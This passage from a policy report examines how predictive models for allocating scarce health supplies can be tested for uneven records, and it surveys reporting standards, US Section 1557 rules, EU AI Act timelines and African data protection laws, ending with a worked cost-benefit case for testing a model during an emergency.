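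The researchers found a similar pattern in the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model explained 15% of the variation in time out of work. With capacity for a quarter of jobseekers, it identified 56% of those who would be unemployed for more than a year. These long-term unemployed made up about 15% of cases, but reaching three-quarters of them required capacity for roughly 40% of jobseekers. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper reached only 1% to 8% fewer than the full model.

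When a vaccine is in short supply, a ministry may be unable to buy extra capacity at any price, so the comparison is more useful for things it can buy, such as blood tests, nurses or mobile teams. The comparison also treats the population as a single group. A group with hardly any records is close to the first row of the table, even if the model does well on average. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues suggest studying improvements for particular groups. Money for better data is likely to help most in the groups with the poorest records.

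### Reporting standards and their limits

Several international standards cover parts of this work. They are voluntary, and they mostly concern a model that advises a doctor about one patient.

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. Among other things, authors should describe missing data, any steps they took on fairness, and performance in important subgroups.
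- PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge whether a model's data and analysis could have biased its results.
- STANDING Together (2024) makes 29 recommendations on health datasets, including that their creators document which groups are missing and why.
- FUTURE-AI (2025) sets out 30 practices from design to monitoring, under principles that include fairness and robustness.
- DECIDE-AI (2022) covers reports of a tool's first use with real patients, including how often staff followed its advice.
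- WHO's 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health gives six principles, one of which is inclusiveness and equity.

STANDING Together most closely matches the audit of people missing from the records, and TRIPOD+AI most closely matches the comparison of error rates. None of the six sets a test for an allocation rule under a fixed supply. A paper can comply fully with TRIPOD+AI and still report that its model works badly for a minority.

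An authority could close much of this gap by adding a page to its report. The page would give the expected supply, the cut-off that follows from it, the true positive rate in each group with its interval, and the results of allocating by age order and by lottery instead.

### What American law requires

The main American rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A regulation published in the Federal Register (2024) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", from AI systems to paper flowcharts. Hospitals and insurers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a direct measure of any of these characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

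This rule would normally cover a score that ranks patients for an antiviral or a triage flowchart used in a crisis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, enforcement by the health department's civil rights office led six states to revise their plans for rationing hospital care. The rule exempts supply chain and inventory tools that are unrelated to clinical decisions, so it probably does not cover most formulas that divide stock between clinics. Hospitals also do not have to search for every tool that uses an indirect measure, such as a postcode, or obtain the developer's training data. Uneven records can therefore cause a tool to do harm without the hospital having a duty to identify it, although the general ban still applies.

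According to the American College of Radiology, hospitals had to comply from May 2025, but a reorganisation of the department and the removal of online guidance left its enforcement plans unclear. A court later struck down parts of the regulation. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the ruling affected only provisions on gender identity, so the duties on decision tools remain in force.

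A change to another civil rights law may weaken them in practice. In July 2026, HHS, the US health department, ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Until then, a policy that disproportionately harmed a racial group could break the department's Title VI rules even if nobody intended the harm. The department will now treat such disparities only as possible evidence of intent. It argues that the old provisions pushed hospitals towards racial balancing. The opposing concern is that gaps in health records are seldom intentional, so patients harmed by them would have little evidence of intent.

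LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the department may start to look for intent in Section 1557 cases too. The change also removed a provision that let programmes give special consideration to race to reach groups they were serving poorly. A reserve based on a deprivation index is now legally safer than one based on race.

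Hospitals may also get less information from developers. Fenwick, a law firm, reports that a December 2025 federal proposal would have dropped the requirement for makers of certified health software to provide "model cards", which describe AI tools. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version cut 14 certification criteria and revised seven. A hospital that wants to run these tests should write its data requirements into the purchase contract.

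### The European Union and African countries

The EU's AI Act treats some health uses as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for healthcare and systems that triage emergency patients. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment delaying many of them took effect on 27 July. The new dates, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Lawmakers delayed the duties partly so that technical standards would be ready first.

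The amendment may also make it easier to compare error rates between ethnic groups, a test that requires sensitive personal data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment extends the legal basis for certain uses of personal data to detect bias.

The AI Act does not cover formulas that follow rules written entirely by people, so it would not apply to a points system like Stanford's, even one that ranked patients badly. The American rule can apply even to a paper flowchart. A model that only divides stock between clinics is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act, because it does not assess individual people.

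In several African countries, the most relevant binding rules are data protection laws. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, Nigeria's of 2023 and South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act all restrict fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. These laws could help a patient denied treatment because of a score, but they do little for a village whose clinic receives too few antimalarials, because the supply forecast uses facility totals rather than personal data and a pharmacist usually approves the result. The African Union's AI strategy of 2024 encourages fair and inclusive systems but does not bind governments.

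In all these places, the law is strictest about ranking patients and has the fewest rules about dividing stock, so a ministry that runs the seven tests on a supply model will mostly do so by choice.

### Testing in an emergency

In an epidemic, an authority can start with a simple rule on the first day and test the model in the meantime. Holding back supplies until testing is finished may lead to more deaths each week. If the simple rule is already in use, testing delays only the benefit the model would add over that rule.

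Suppose a simple rule reaches 3,000 people in need a week. The model would reach 3,600 if it works and 2,400 if its records are badly uneven. If the model is sound, delaying its use for a one-week test means reaching 600 fewer people. If it is faulty and nobody would otherwise notice for ten weeks, the test means reaching 6,000 more. The test is worth running if the chance of a fault is above 1 in 11. If good monitoring would reveal the fault after two weeks, the test means reaching only 1,200 more, and the chance has to be above 1 in 3.

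The case for testing a model before using it is strongest where monitoring is weak. It is weaker where the model does much better than any simple rule, as it might when a new disease mainly threatens people with a few uncommon conditions. Waiting for a perfect sample would then be a mistake.

A team that already has the data can, within days, test the model with some record entries deleted, compare its allocations with those made by age or lottery, and read through its priority list. Surveys and blood tests take longer, so a ministry should do them between emergencies, when it can also agree on which groups to compare and a rule for stopping. If the ministry has to introduce the model one district at a time anyway, choosing the order at random adds almost no delay.
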